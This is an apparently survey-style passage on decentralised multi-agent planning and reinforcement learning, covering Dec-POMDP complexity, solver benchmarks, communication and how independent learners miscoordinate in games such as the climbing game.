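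Some of these prescriptions differ in ways that do not matter. If both agents have only listened, hearing left and then right gives an agent the same information about the tiger, and about what the other agent heard, as hearing right and then left. A planner can merge such histories without loss. After three listens, only the number of growls from the left matters, so the eight possible sequences reduce to four cases. This cuts the number of joint prescriptions at the fourth step from 43 million back to 6,561.

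Merging agents works less well. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026) studies large groups of interchangeable agents and replaces the list of who did what with a count of how many agents did each thing. The model's size and the computation needed to evaluate one joint policy then grow polynomially with the number of agents instead of exponentially. But policies must depend on these counts, which can take many more values than one agent's observation, so the number of possible policies is even larger than before.

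### How hard the problem is in general

These counts measure how much work one method takes. To find out whether a better method could avoid that work, Bernstein and colleagues studied a yes-or-no version of the problem: given a Dec-POMDP, a horizon and a number K, does some joint policy have a value of at least K?

The answer uses three classes of problem. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in time that grows polynomially with the size of the input. PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take. NEXP contains those for which every "yes" answer has a proof that may be exponentially long but that an algorithm can check in exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

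| Finite-horizon problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
| MDP | P-complete |
| POMDP | PSPACE-complete |
| Dec-MDP or Dec-POMDP with two or more agents | NEXP-complete |

The last row assumes that the horizon is shorter than the number of states. Without that limit, the problem is at least as hard, but may fall outside NEXP. Bernstein and colleagues first proved the result for Dec-MDPs only with three or more agents, then extended it to two in their 2002 journal version (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*).

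It is fairly easy to see that the problem belongs to NEXP. A joint policy is an exponentially long table of histories and actions, and an algorithm can check its value in exponential time. To prove that nothing in NEXP is harder, Bernstein and colleagues start from a tiling problem that was already known to be NEXP-complete. It asks whether square tiles of certain types can fill an n × n grid, given a required tile for the top-left corner and rules about which types may sit side by side or one above the other. The input is short because it gives n in binary. They turn any such puzzle into a Dec-POMDP with two agents:

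1. The environment picks two squares of the grid at random, one bit of their coordinates at a time. Agent 1 sees only the bits for square 1, and agent 2 sees only the bits for square 2.
2. The state records how the squares are related: whether they are the same square, whether square 1 is the top-left corner, and whether square 2 is directly to the right of square 1 or directly below it. Simple automata can work this out bit by bit, so the model stays small.
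3. Each agent names a tile type for its own square.
4. The team receives 0 if the tiles obey the rules for squares in that relation, and −1 otherwise. If both agents have the same square, they must name the same tile.

An agent's history is the position of its square, so its policy is a complete tiling that assigns a tile to every position. The test for identical squares forces both agents to use the same tiling, and the other tests check that the tiling is valid. The team can therefore get an expected reward of 0 exactly when a valid tiling exists. With n = 1,024, the environment needs only 40 steps to pick the squares, but each policy must assign tiles to 1,048,576 positions.

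This game is easy for a single controller because it sees both squares. It can pick any two tiles that fit together and can give the same square a different tile next time. The separate agents have to commit to one tiling in advance because neither sees the other's square.

### Which of these gaps are proved

Mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP are different classes, so no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. MDPs are in P, so planning for a team with private observations is provably harder than planning for a single controller that sees the state.

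The gap between a Dec-POMDP and a POMDP is less certain. Every problem in PSPACE is also in NEXP, but NEXP is only conjectured to contain harder ones. In November 2026, Garrido-Merchán still stated the consequence conditionally: no polynomial-time method can turn every Dec-POMDP into a POMDP of polynomial size unless PSPACE, NEXP and the class between them, EXP, are all the same. The coordinator's POMDP does not contradict this, because it is exponentially large. Bernstein and colleagues say that exact algorithms will "most likely" need doubly exponential time in the worst case, which also rests on a conjecture.

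### Approximation, long horizons and easier classes

Approximating the optimal solution of a Dec-MDP is as hard in the worst case as finding it exactly. Zinovi Rabinovich and colleagues proved this in 2003, and Goldman and Zilberstein (2004) cite the proof in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*. The result matters because engineers seldom need the exact optimum. The tiling proof does not rule out easy approximation, because if a tiling of the 1,024-square grid has one pair of neighbours that don't fit, the agents lose less than a trillionth of a point on average.

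With no fixed end and no discount, whether a good enough policy exists is undecidable: no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. This is already true for a single agent in a POMDP, so separate information is not the cause. A discount factor γ below 1 makes the problem manageable in principle. If no reward exceeds M in absolute value, the rewards after step h change the total by at most γʰM/(1 − γ), so a planner can ignore everything after a late enough step and stay within any chosen error.

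Some teams are easier to plan for because the agents affect each other less. Goldman and Zilberstein describe two robots that move about a grid and try to meet. The state consists of the robots' two positions. The transitions are independent because each robot's next position depends only on its own position and action, and the observations are independent because what each robot observes depends only on its own movements. The transitions stop being independent if the robots can push the same obstacle from opposite sides, and the observations stop being independent if each robot carries a lamp that changes what the other can see.

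If the transitions and observations are independent and each robot knows its own position exactly, a robot gains nothing by remembering how it got there. Its policy needs one action for each position and step, so on a grid of 100 squares with 10 steps the table has at most 1,000 entries. An algorithm can check a table of this size quickly, and Raphen Becker and colleagues showed in 2004 that a class of such problems is NP-complete, which is far below NEXP. If the team's reward is also the sum of each robot's own reward, the problem splits into independent MDPs. Goldman and Zilberstein also give polynomial-time algorithms for some problems in which the agents must reach a goal.

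### What solvers can do

Worst-case results are a poor guide to how hard any particular problem is, and solvers have improved a great deal on standard problems. In 2008, one of the best exact methods took 534 seconds on the four-step tiger problem. FB-HSVI, a solver that Dibangoye and colleagues published in 2013, took 1.36 seconds. The two ran on different machines, but Dibangoye and colleagues expected this to change the times by only a small factor.

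The conversion to occupancy states produced only part of the speed-up. A version of the solver that went through every joint prescription took 9,164 seconds on the same problem. Using a constraint solver to pick good prescriptions without listing them all cut the time to 2.66 seconds, and merging histories cut it to 1.36 seconds.

Al-Husseini and colleagues (2026) describe the search method RS-MAA∗ as the best exact solver. It extends partial joint policies one decision at a time, such as what agent 1 does after hearing left twice. For each partial policy, it adds the expected reward of the steps already planned to an optimistic estimate of the reward from the remaining steps, and it always extends the policy with the highest total. When the policy with the highest total is complete, it must be optimal, because even the optimistic totals for the others are no higher.

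Treating the team as a single controller gives these optimistic estimates. The three-step tiger problem is worth 5.19 if the agents share nothing, about 13.0 if they immediately share what they hear, and 38 if they can see the tiger's position from the second step on. Oliehoek and colleagues proved that such values always come in this order. The higher values are easier to compute, so a planner can use them to rule out bad policies for a team that has no single controller.

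Al-Husseini and colleagues tested RS-MAA∗ on a desktop processor. It took 1 second on the tiger problem with eight steps, 6 seconds with nine and 271 seconds with ten. On a problem in which two robots push boxes, it took 18 seconds with four steps and used up the 16 gigabytes of available memory with five.

Approximate solvers go much further. Koops, Junges and Jansen, in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A* (2024), report policies for problems with up to 2,000 steps under a ten-minute time limit. Their method, PF-MAA∗, gives up the guarantee of optimality but can compute an upper bound to show how much there might be left to gain. Sinha and colleagues (2026) compared it with FB-HSVI and with their own method, RS-CPI, whose agents had only two internal memory states each:

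| Problem | Steps | FB-HSVI | PF-MAA∗ | RS-CPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 10 | 15.18 | 15.18 | 13.76 |
| Tiger | 100 | 170.90 | 170.91 | 120.30 |
| Box pushing | 10 | 223.74 | 224.28 | 223.78 |
| Box pushing | 50 | 1,134.70 | 1,209.80 | 1,192.46 |
| Mars rovers | 100 | 249.92 | 234.06 | 252.63 |

No method does best on every problem. The box-pushing results also give reason to be careful with claims of optimality. In 2013, Dibangoye and colleagues reported a value of 220.45 for ten steps as within 0.01 of the best possible. Later results show that it was not, if the problem's settings were the same.

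RS-CPI runs in polynomial time because it improves one agent's policy at a time and stops at a local optimum. Such searches easily get stuck, as happened to Nair and colleagues. Sinha and colleagues' remedy is to replace the average of a reward X with (1/λ) log E[e^(λX)], which gives high rewards extra weight. They illustrate it with a one-step game in which the team gets 2 if both agents choose A, 6 if both choose B and −10 if they differ. If agent 2 currently chooses A 90% of the time, agent 1 gets 0.8 on average from A and −8.4 from B, so under the ordinary average it chooses A and the pair stays at 2. With λ = 1, A scores 1.9 and B scores 3.7, so agent 1 switches to B and agent 2 follows. The algorithm then lowers λ to zero, so it ends up improving the ordinary average.

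It also changes policies gradually instead of all at once. When Sinha and colleagues removed both features, the search on the 20-step tiger problem ended at −40, the value of listening at every step. With both features, it reached 27.63.

Their results also suggest that the number of states is a poor guide to difficulty, and that a problem is hard to plan for when good decisions depend on long private histories. The Mars rovers problem has 256 states, yet rovers with no memory, which react only to their latest observation, scored 252.63 over 100 steps, better than either of the other solvers. The tiger problem has only two states, but agents without memory scored −123, and four memory states raised this to 152, still well below 171.

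Special structure, such as deterministic dynamics, can also help. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) adapts Nair and colleagues' approach of improving one agent at a time to large problems of this kind.

### What communication buys

When sharing is free and instant, the agents have no private information. The coordinator's prescription to each agent is then just an action, and the problem is a POMDP with a single controller.

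Sharing with a delay limits how much information stays private. If the agents in the tiger problem learn each other's sounds one step late, each has only one private sound, so the planner chooses among 81 joint prescriptions at each step, however long the problem lasts. With a two-step delay, the number stays at 6,561. If the agents instead share everything at regular intervals, the number grows between exchanges and then drops back. Nayyar and colleagues' method covers all these arrangements, and Mahajan and Mannan note that researchers had already used variations of the method for several of the arrangements separately.

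If sending messages reduces the team's reward, planning is as hard in the worst case as it is without messages. Goldman and Zilberstein found this for every class of problem they studied. This makes sense because in some problems the penalty is so large that the agents should never send a message, and a planner has to be able to solve those too.

In many real teams, the chance to communicate depends on where the agents are and what they are doing. Al-Husseini and colleagues model this as semi-decentralised control. At each step, the state and the agents' actions affect which agents, if any, can pool their histories on a shared blackboard, while the others act alone. Full pooling, no sharing, delayed sharing and messages that carry a penalty are all special cases. The general problem is still NEXP-complete.

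Their experiments show that the place where agents can communicate may matter more than how often they can. In the Mars rovers problem, they put a communication beacon either at a site that the rovers survey or at a site where they drill:

| Sharing | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.18 | 13.27 | 18.62 |
| At the survey site | 10.55 | 13.27 | 18.62 |
| At the drill site | 10.87 | 14.39 | 20.06 |
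| Always | 10.87 | 14.39 | 20.07 |

A beacon at the drill site gave almost as much value as permanent contact, while one at the survey site added nothing over five or six steps. In another test, aircraft and boats moved patients from aid stations to hospitals. Over seven steps, the value was 3.27 with no contact, 6.36 with occasional contact and 6.62 with constant contact.

Occasional contact does not always make planning easier, though. It cut the planning time for ten steps of the tiger problem from 271 seconds to less than one. But for eight steps of the medical problem, the planner took 156 seconds without contact and 1 second with constant contact, while with occasional contact it ran out of memory.

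Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, ask how much sharing is enough to make planning tractable. An information structure is quasi-classical if each agent always knows everything that was available to any agent whose earlier actions affected its observations. The tiger problem without sharing is not quasi-classical, because agent 1 can spoil agent 2's next sound by opening a door, and agent 2 does not know what agent 1 had heard. Sharing with a one-step delay makes it quasi-classical, because by the next step agent 2 has learned what agent 1 heard and did.

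In the paper's model, agents share some baseline information without penalty and can share more at a penalty. If the baseline sharing is not quasi-classical, the problem is intractable in general. If it is quasi-classical and the extra messages meet certain conditions, the paper gives planning algorithms that take quasi-polynomial time in several examples. Quasi-polynomial functions, such as n^(log n), can grow faster than any polynomial but grow much more slowly than an exponential.

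Liu and colleagues convert the problem into one where the common-information belief does not depend on the agents' strategies. In the tiger problem with a one-step delay, the shared memory lists the sounds and actions, so the probability that the tiger is on the left is the same whatever rules produced those actions. If the agents see only each other's actions, they need to know the rules to interpret those actions, and the planner has to work out the rules and the beliefs together.

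### What the reduction assumes

A planner can treat a team as one controller only if three conditions hold.

The planner has to know the model, because every update of an occupancy state uses the transition and observation functions. Agents that have to learn how their environment works therefore cannot simply run the dynamic program. Liu and colleagues give learning algorithms for some quasi-classical problems, but these depend on the agents sharing much of their information.

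The agents also need a common reward, because the dynamic program maximises a single number. If each agent had its own reward, one set of prescriptions could be better for agent 1 and another better for agent 2, and the method would have no basis for choosing between them. Garrido-Merchán points out that in this case there is, in general, no best joint policy, only equilibria.

Finally, every agent has to follow its prescriptions. The optimal plan for the three-step tiger problem is worth 5.19 because each agent can count on the other to listen twice before opening a door. Suppose agent 1 follows the plan, but agent 2 comes from another developer and opens the door opposite the first growl it hears in the second step, then listens in the third. The first step still gives −2. The second averages −7.5 because agent 2 acts on a single sound. Opening the door also moves the tiger, which makes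 agent 1's second sound uninformative. In the third step, agent 1 therefore opens a door at random half the time, and the step averages −24. The total is −33.5, and agent 1 has no way of noticing that anything is wrong. This happens even though both agents have the same reward and agent 1's policy is half of an optimal pair, because the planner's guarantee applies only if someone can install both policies.

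## How each agent's learning changes the problem for the others

If nobody can install a joint policy in all the agents, each may have to find its own policy by trial and error. Even if they share a reward and can see the whole state of the environment, they may end up with a much worse joint policy than a single controller would learn. Each agent's policy is part of the problem the others are trying to solve, and that policy changes while they are learning.

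### What an independent learner experiences

An independent learner learns from its own observations, actions and rewards, as if the other agents were part of the environment. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, contrast it with a joint-action learner, which also observes what the others do. They consider independent learning appropriate for an agent that does not know about the others, cannot identify their actions or has no reason to think they act strategically. Independent learning also keeps the learning problem small. In an example from *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012), seven agents have six actions each. Independent learners need 42 values in total for each state, whereas a table of joint actions needs 6⁷ = 279,936.

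The other agents still affect what the learner experiences. Li, Bao and Gao (2025), in *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Context Modeling Problem*, write this out for a multi-agent MDP, where every agent sees the state. If a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions and π₋ᵢ for their policies, agent i faces these transitions and rewards:

P̄ᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) P(s′ | s, a)

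R̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) R(s, a)

Both sums run over everything the other agents might do. The true functions P and R stay the same, but agent i experiences only the averages P̄ᵢ and R̄ᵢ, which can change whenever another agent changes its policy. Researchers call this non-stationarity. If the other agents do not learn, the averages stay fixed, and *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) concludes that ordinary single-agent learning is then enough.

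### Partners with a hidden past

Private observations add a complication that has nothing to do with learning. In a Dec-POMDP, the other agents act on their own histories h₋ᵢ, which agent i cannot see. After history hᵢ, its average reward for action aᵢ is

R̄ᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = Σ P(s, h₋ᵢ | hᵢ) Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | h₋ᵢ) R(s, a)

The outer sum runs over the states and the others' possible histories, weighted by agent i's multi-agent belief. If the others' policies are fixed, agent i faces the larger POMDP that Nair and colleagues used to compute best responses. Amato notes that an independent learner faces the same POMDP without knowing it.

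Suppose two agents earn 1 whenever they choose the same side, left or right. Agent 2 never learns. It alternates between the sides and starts each ten-step episode on a random one. If agent 1 has no memory, agent 2's moves look random to it, and it averages 5 per episode whichever side it chooses. If agent 1 remembers its last action and reward, it can work out agent 2's next move from the second step on and averages 9.5.

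Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) ran a more elaborate version in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*. Four agents had to predict each other's actions, and each saw only what its two neighbours had just done. Two of the agents repeated fixed cycles of actions from a random starting point. The other two learned to predict well if their neural networks had memory and did worse without it.

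Memory works when the partner's policy is fixed because, after any given history, each of agent 1's actions has the same average reward in the thousandth episode as in the first. If the partner is learning, that average can change. In the tiger problem, for example, the value of opening a door after one growl depends on the partner's policy, so it can change as the partner learns, even if agent 1 remembers more of the current episode.

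Both effects can occur together, as in an early experiment in Tan's *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (1993). Two hunters on a grid chased two randomly moving prey, and could catch one only if both hunters were in its cell or next to it. Each hunter learned independently to head straight for a prey. They succeeded if they chose the same one and lost time if they did not, and their results kept fluctuating.

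Tan attributed the independent hunters' difficulty to their inability to tell whether a partner was nearby or far away. Hunters that could also see their partner learned more slowly at first, because they had more situations to learn about, but they soon overtook the independent hunters and ended up catching prey much faster. The hunters that could see their partner were also learning at the same time as each other, so much of the independent hunters' difficulty must have come from not seeing their partners.

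### The climbing game

To study the effect of learning alone, it helps to remove everything hidden from the environment. Claus and Boutilier's climbing game has no state and lasts one step, which the agents repeat many times. Both receive the same payoff:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
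| **Agent 1 plays C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The agents do not know these numbers. Each one only finds out what its own actions earn on average, which depends on what the other is doing. The highest value in each case is in bold:

| The other agent | Agent 1: A | Agent 1: B | Agent 1: C | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | −6.33 | −5.67 | **1.67** | −6.33 | −7.67 | **3.67** |
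| Always plays C | 0 | **6** | 5 | 0 | 0 | **5** |
| Always plays B | −30 | **7** | 0 | −30 | **7** | 6 |
| Always plays A | **11** | −30 | 0 | **11** | −30 | 0 |

At first both agents try actions at random, so C looks best to both and they settle on (C, C), which pays 5. Agent 1 then finds that B pays 6 against a partner that plays C. Once agent 1 plays B, agent 2 finds that B pays 7 and C only 6, so the pair moves to (B, B). This is an equilibrium, so they stay there. The best joint action, (A, A), pays 11, but an agent that moves to A alone gets −30.

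Claus and Boutilier observed this path when they let two learners play the game about 2,500 times. Their agents explored less and less over time. This matters because each step of the climb requires a fairly predictable partner. Suppose agent 2 plays C but picks at random some fraction of the time. Agent 1 does better with B than with C only if that fraction is below 12%, because above that it meets A too often and loses 30. Agent 2 then does better by switching to B only if agent 1 explores less than about 8% of the time.

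Matignon and colleagues later ran 500 trials with exploration settings they had tuned for the best results. Ordinary independent learners found (A, A) in 16% of them.

### Why good actions look bad

Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the climbing game to illustrate relative overgeneralisation, in which agents prefer an action that does tolerably well whatever the others do over one that belongs to the best joint action. In this game, the reward for action C is never below 0, while the reward for A can be 11 or −30, depending on the partner's action. If agent 2 chooses only between A and B, A is agent 1's best action only when agent 2 plays A more than 73% of the time. But agent 2 has no reason to play A that often until agent 1 does.

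*Deep Maximum Q-Learning* (Dam, 2022) gives a hunting example that shows how this gets worse as agents have more actions. Two hunters next to their prey can each move left, move right, wait or try to catch it. They earn r if both try and lose p if only one does. If a hunter's partner picks each action with equal probability, trying has an expected reward of (r − 3p)/4 and any other action −p/4, so trying looks worse once p exceeds r/2. If the hunters can also move up and down, the chance that the partner tries falls from one in four to one in six, and trying looks worse once p exceeds r/4. Each hunter then tries less often, which gives the other less reason to try.

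Matignon and colleagues define a related property of the payoffs. An equilibrium is shadowed by another joint policy if the worst payoff when one agent alone deviates from the equilibrium is lower than the worst payoff when one agent alone deviates from the other policy. In the climbing game, the payoff can fall to −30 if one agent alone leaves (A, A) or (B, B), but it never falls below 0 if one agent alone leaves (C, C). So (C, C) shadows both equilibria, although it is not an equilibrium itself.

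Miscoordination occurs when agents choose actions that belong to different good joint actions. In the climbing game, A belongs to one equilibrium and B to another, and the agents receive −30 if one plays A and the other plays B. Miscoordination can happen even if every agent has learned which of its actions are good. In Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, the agents receive 10 if both play a or both play c, 2 if both play b, a penalty k if one plays a and the other c, and 0 otherwise. Since a and c each belong to a different best joint action, the agents face the tie-breaking problem of a multi-agent MDP, which Matignon and colleagues call the Pareto-selection problem.

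The penalty game can also produce relative overgeneralisation. Against a random partner, a and c each have an expected payoff of (10 + k)/3 and b has one of 2/3, so b looks best whenever k is below −8. With k = −100, Claus and Boutilier considered it virtually certain that their learners would settle for b.

In experiments by Matignon and colleagues, whether separate learners settled on a best joint action depended heavily on how they explored. The agents chose actions almost at random at first and more selectively as a setting called the temperature fell. When the researchers multiplied the temperature by 0.9 after each play, no trial ended at a best joint action. With a factor of 0.997, 97% did, but with 0.998 the figure fell to 73%, probably because the agents were still exploring a good deal when the trials ended. The right factor depends on the game, so an engineer who doesn't know the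 payoffs has little basis for choosing it.

The same difficulty appears in games with several states. In one game tested by Matignon and colleagues, agent 1 can choose a safe route or lead the team to a state where both agents must pick the same action to earn a larger reward. Independent learners took the better route in all 200 trials when there was no penalty for a mismatch, but in only 6% of trials when the penalty was 100.

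### What breaks in Q-learning

Most of these experiments used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q of the long-run value of each action. In a Dec-POMDP, agent i keeps one estimate for each of its histories and actions. After each step, it makes the update

Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) + α[r + γ max Qᵢ(hᵢ′, a′) − Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ)]

where hᵢ′ is the new history, the maximum is over the agent's next actions a′ and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. In a repeated one-step game, there is no next action and the bracket is just r − Qᵢ(aᵢ).

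For a single agent in an MDP, the estimates converge to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action and reduces α at a suitable rate. The proof also requires fixed transition and reward probabilities, but these change when other agents are learning. Claus and Boutilier showed that in repeated games with a common payoff, independent learners still reach an equilibrium if they gradually stop exploring, though not necessarily the best one. Amato wrote in 2024 that it is an open question which assumptions make independent Q-learning converge in Dec-POMDPs, and what it converges to. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that a different learning algorithm converges to an approximate equilibrium in a restricted class of games, where the agents affect each other's rewards but not each other's states.

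Reducing α helps a single agent average out noise, but it also makes the agent slow to notice that its partner has changed. Suppose agent 2 in the climbing game averages all the rewards each action has earned. While agent 1 was playing C, agent 2 tried C 100 times for an average of 5 and B 10 times for an average of 0. Agent 1 now switches permanently to B, so agent 2 earns 7 from B and 6 from C. If agent 2 tries B once in every 100 plays, it needs 59 more tries of B, or 5,900 plays, before B's average overtakes C's. Claus and Boutilier warn that such delays may make their convergence result of little practical use in complicated games.

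A high learning rate causes the opposite problem. Suppose both agents have found (A, A) and value A at 11, and agent 2 then tries B once. Agent 1 receives −30. With α = 0.5, its value for A drops to 11 + 0.5 × (−30 − 11) = −9.5, which is below the 0 that C earns against A, so agent 1 switches to C. Agent 2 goes back to A but now earns 0, and its estimate of A starts to fall. With α = 0.1, agent 1 would have stayed with A because its estimate would have dropped only to 6.9.

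Matignon and colleagues call this the alter-exploration problem. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one of them is exploring is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 10%, the chance is 19% for two agents and 65% for ten. Matignon and colleagues set ε to 0.05% in a simulation where 270 agents jointly moved an object across a surface, and at least one agent was still exploring in about one step out of eight.

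Random rewards make it even harder for an agent to tell what caused a result. In one variant of the climbing game, (B, B) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of always giving 7. An agent that plays B and receives 0 cannot tell whether it was unlucky or its partner chose a different action. It also cannot safely dismiss low rewards as its partner's mistakes, because the occasional 14 would then make B look better than A.

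### Experience with partners that no longer exist

Many learning programs store past experience in a replay buffer and train their neural networks on random samples from it. Old experience remains accurate for a single agent because the environment still responds to each action in the same way, but an independent learner's stored rewards also depend on what the other agents were doing at the time. Li and colleagues point out that the samples describe the other agents' average policy over training, which those agents may no longer follow.

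Suppose agent 1 in the climbing game stores its last 10,000 plays. Agent 2 played B in all of them and has just switched to A, so agent 1 should now play A as well. After 5,000 more plays, half of the stored plays still date from when agent 2 played B. If agent 1 has kept trying all its actions throughout, the stored rewards average −9.5 for A, −11.5 for B and 0 for C, so C looks best. A's average overtakes C's only about 7,300 plays after the switch. Agent 2 may switch away from A before then, because it earns 0 with A while agent 1 plays C, and could earn 5 by playing C too.

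Replay buffers cause another problem if agents draw their samples separately. One agent may train on recent episodes while another trains on old ones, so they adapt to each other's behavior from different points in training. Amato reports that this makes learning noisy and unstable, and that some early multi-agent systems did better with replay buffers turned off.

### Policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. After an episode with return G, agent i changes its policy's parameters in the direction G∇log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), which makes actions that led to high returns more likely. The joint policy is the product of the agents' policies, so its logarithm is a sum in which only agent i's term depends on agent i's parameters. Leonid Peshkin and colleagues used this in 2000 to show that the agents' separate updates together equal the step a central learner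 would take to improve the same separate policies.

Policy gradients therefore have stronger guarantees than Q-learning, but Amato stresses that these guarantees assume all agents run the same algorithm and update at the same time on the same episodes. Robots from different companies are unlikely to meet those conditions. The guarantees also cover only a local optimum. In the climbing game, two agents that start by choosing actions at random receive an average reward of −3.44. The gradient then makes only C more likely for both agents, because it is the only action whose value is above that average. They start by making A less likely, just as Q-learners do, even though every update correctly follows the gradient of the team's average reward.

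### A single controller in the same game

A single controller learning the climbing game keeps a separate estimate for each of the nine joint actions. When it tries (A, B) and receives −30, it lowers its estimate for that pair and leaves its estimate for (A, A) unchanged. The payoffs are fixed, so it needs only nine plays to learn that (A, A) yields 11. It avoids relative overgeneralisation because it never averages over a partner's actions, and it avoids miscoordination because it picks both actions together. Its past experience stays valid, and it can identify its own exploratory actions. If it uses policy gradients, the probability of (A, A) rises fastest from the start because its payoff is furthest above the average of −3.44.

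Observing the other agent's actions isn't enough to get these advantages. Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners observe both actions and can learn the whole payoff table, but each still controls only its own action. Each agent values its actions by weighting the payoffs by how often its partner has played each action. If the partner has been playing at random, the agent values A at −6.33, as an independent learner would, even though it has learned that (A, A) yields 11. In a simpler game that gives 10 for matching actions and 0 otherwise, joint-action learners coordinated only slightly faster than independent ones.

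The agents in the climbing game share a reward, and the game has no hidden state. A planner could assign action A to both agents, and they would earn 11 without knowing anything about each other. They end up with 7 only because each agent has to learn while the other is still learning.

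## Methods and guarantees for agents that learn separately

Agents that cannot train together can still change how they update their own policies. Researchers have devised several ways to do this, and some produce much better joint policies in experiments. Researchers have also proved that separate learners reach an equilibrium in certain classes of problem, but that equilibrium may be a poor one.

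### Giving bad results less weight

In the climbing game, action A looks bad at first because an independent learner averages in the −30 it receives when its partner plays B. An optimistic learner gives less weight to such results because it assumes its partner will eventually choose the action that works best with A.

Lauer and Riedmiller introduced distributed Q-learning in 2000. An agent using this method raises its estimate when a result is better than expected and ignores worse results. In *Exploring the effects of conditioning Independent Q-Learners on the sufficient plan-time statistic*, Mandersloot (2020) notes that this always leads to the best equilibrium in a multi-agent MDP without randomness, if there is a single best equilibrium.

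Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, takes some account of bad results. It has one learning rate, α, for increases and a smaller one, β, for decreases:

d = r + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, aᵢ)

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + αd if d ≥ 0

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + βd if d < 0

This is ordinary Q-learning when β = α and distributed Q-learning when β = 0. In a Dec-POMDP, the agent's history replaces s.

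In the climbing game, an ordinary learner with α = 0.5 that values A at 11 abandons it after its partner tries B once. A hysteretic learner with β = 0.05 lowers its estimate only to 11 + 0.05 × (−30 − 11) = 8.95, so it keeps playing A.

Hysteretic updates also help at the start, when both agents act at random. If the learning rates are small and α is ten times β, the estimates settle near these values:

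| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, ordinary | −6.33 | −5.67 | **1.67** |
| Agent 1, hysteretic | **6.67** | 4.76 | 4.17 |
| Agent 2, ordinary | −6.33 | −7.67 | **3.67** |
| Agent 2, hysteretic | **6.67** | 3.33 | 5.42 |

Both hysteretic learners now prefer A. If α were less than seven times β, agent 2 would still prefer C, so a suitable ratio depends on payoffs the agents don't know.

The drawback appears when rewards are random. In the variant where (B, B) yields 14 or 0 with equal probability, an agent using the same ten-to-one ratio values B at about 12.7 when its partner plays B. The true average is 7, but the estimate exceeds the 11 that (A, A) yields, so the agents would prefer (B, B), the worse pair.

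Lenient learning is meant to avoid this by making the agent less optimistic over time. Each action in each state has a temperature that falls as the agent tries that action there more often. While the temperature is high, the agent ignores most bad results, and once it is low, the estimates approach ordinary averages. The value of (B, B) would then fall back to 7. But if the temperature falls before the partner has settled on A, the agent again averages over its partner's mistakes.

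Li and colleagues also point out that optimistic updates do not address non-stationarity and that they can make a neural network overestimate values, because the network corrects overestimates more slowly than underestimates.

### Taking turns

If only one agent learns at a time, its partners' policies stay fixed, so its learning problem is stationary. Kraemer and Banerjee tested this with Q-learning in *Informed Initial Policies for Learning in Finite Horizon Dec-POMDPs*. One agent applied the usual update to its own histories while the other followed a fixed policy, and then the two swapped roles. Nair and colleagues used the same approach for planning, but computed each agent's best response from the model instead of having the agent learn it by trial and error.

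An agent that has not yet had a turn needs some policy to follow in the meantime, and the choice turned out to matter a great deal. These are average values for the three-step tiger problem over 50 runs of about 30 million episodes, worked out from the reported errors:

| How the agents learned | Average value |
|---|---|
| Both at the same time | 4.4 |
| In turns, starting from a randomly chosen fixed policy | −25.2 |
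| In turns, starting from random actions | −0.3 |
| In turns, starting from the best policy that ignores observations | 5.19 |

The last two rows differ because each agent had only one turn to learn. With a partner that acts at random, the first learner does best to listen at every step. The second learner's best response is to listen twice and open a door if both growls came from the other side, and this pair of policies is worth −0.3. A second turn for the first learner would have brought the pair to the optimum of 5.19.

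The best policy that ignores observations is to listen at every step. From there, the first learner switches directly to listening twice and then opening, and the second learner follows. The agents found this starting policy without a model by announcing their action sets and the random seeds behind their exploration, so that each could work out what the other was trying. Robots could not exchange this information if their makers had never communicated.

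Kraemer and Banerjee describe taking turns as hill climbing in which a different agent takes each step. If the learning agent finds its best response, its turn cannot make the team worse off, but the climb can stop at a local optimum. *Dealing With Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues, 2023) proves that sequential learning converges to a joint policy that no single agent can improve, whereas simultaneous independent learning does not always converge. Sequential learning is slower because only one agent learns at a time, and the agents have to agree whose turn it is.

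### Learning at different speeds

Nekoei and colleagues let all agents learn at once but at different rates. One agent learns at full speed while the others update more slowly, so the fast learner's partners change only a little. This is a compromise between taking turns, where the slow rate is zero, and ordinary independent learning, where all rates are equal. On a standard set of cooperative tasks, the method outperformed the best existing decentralised methods.

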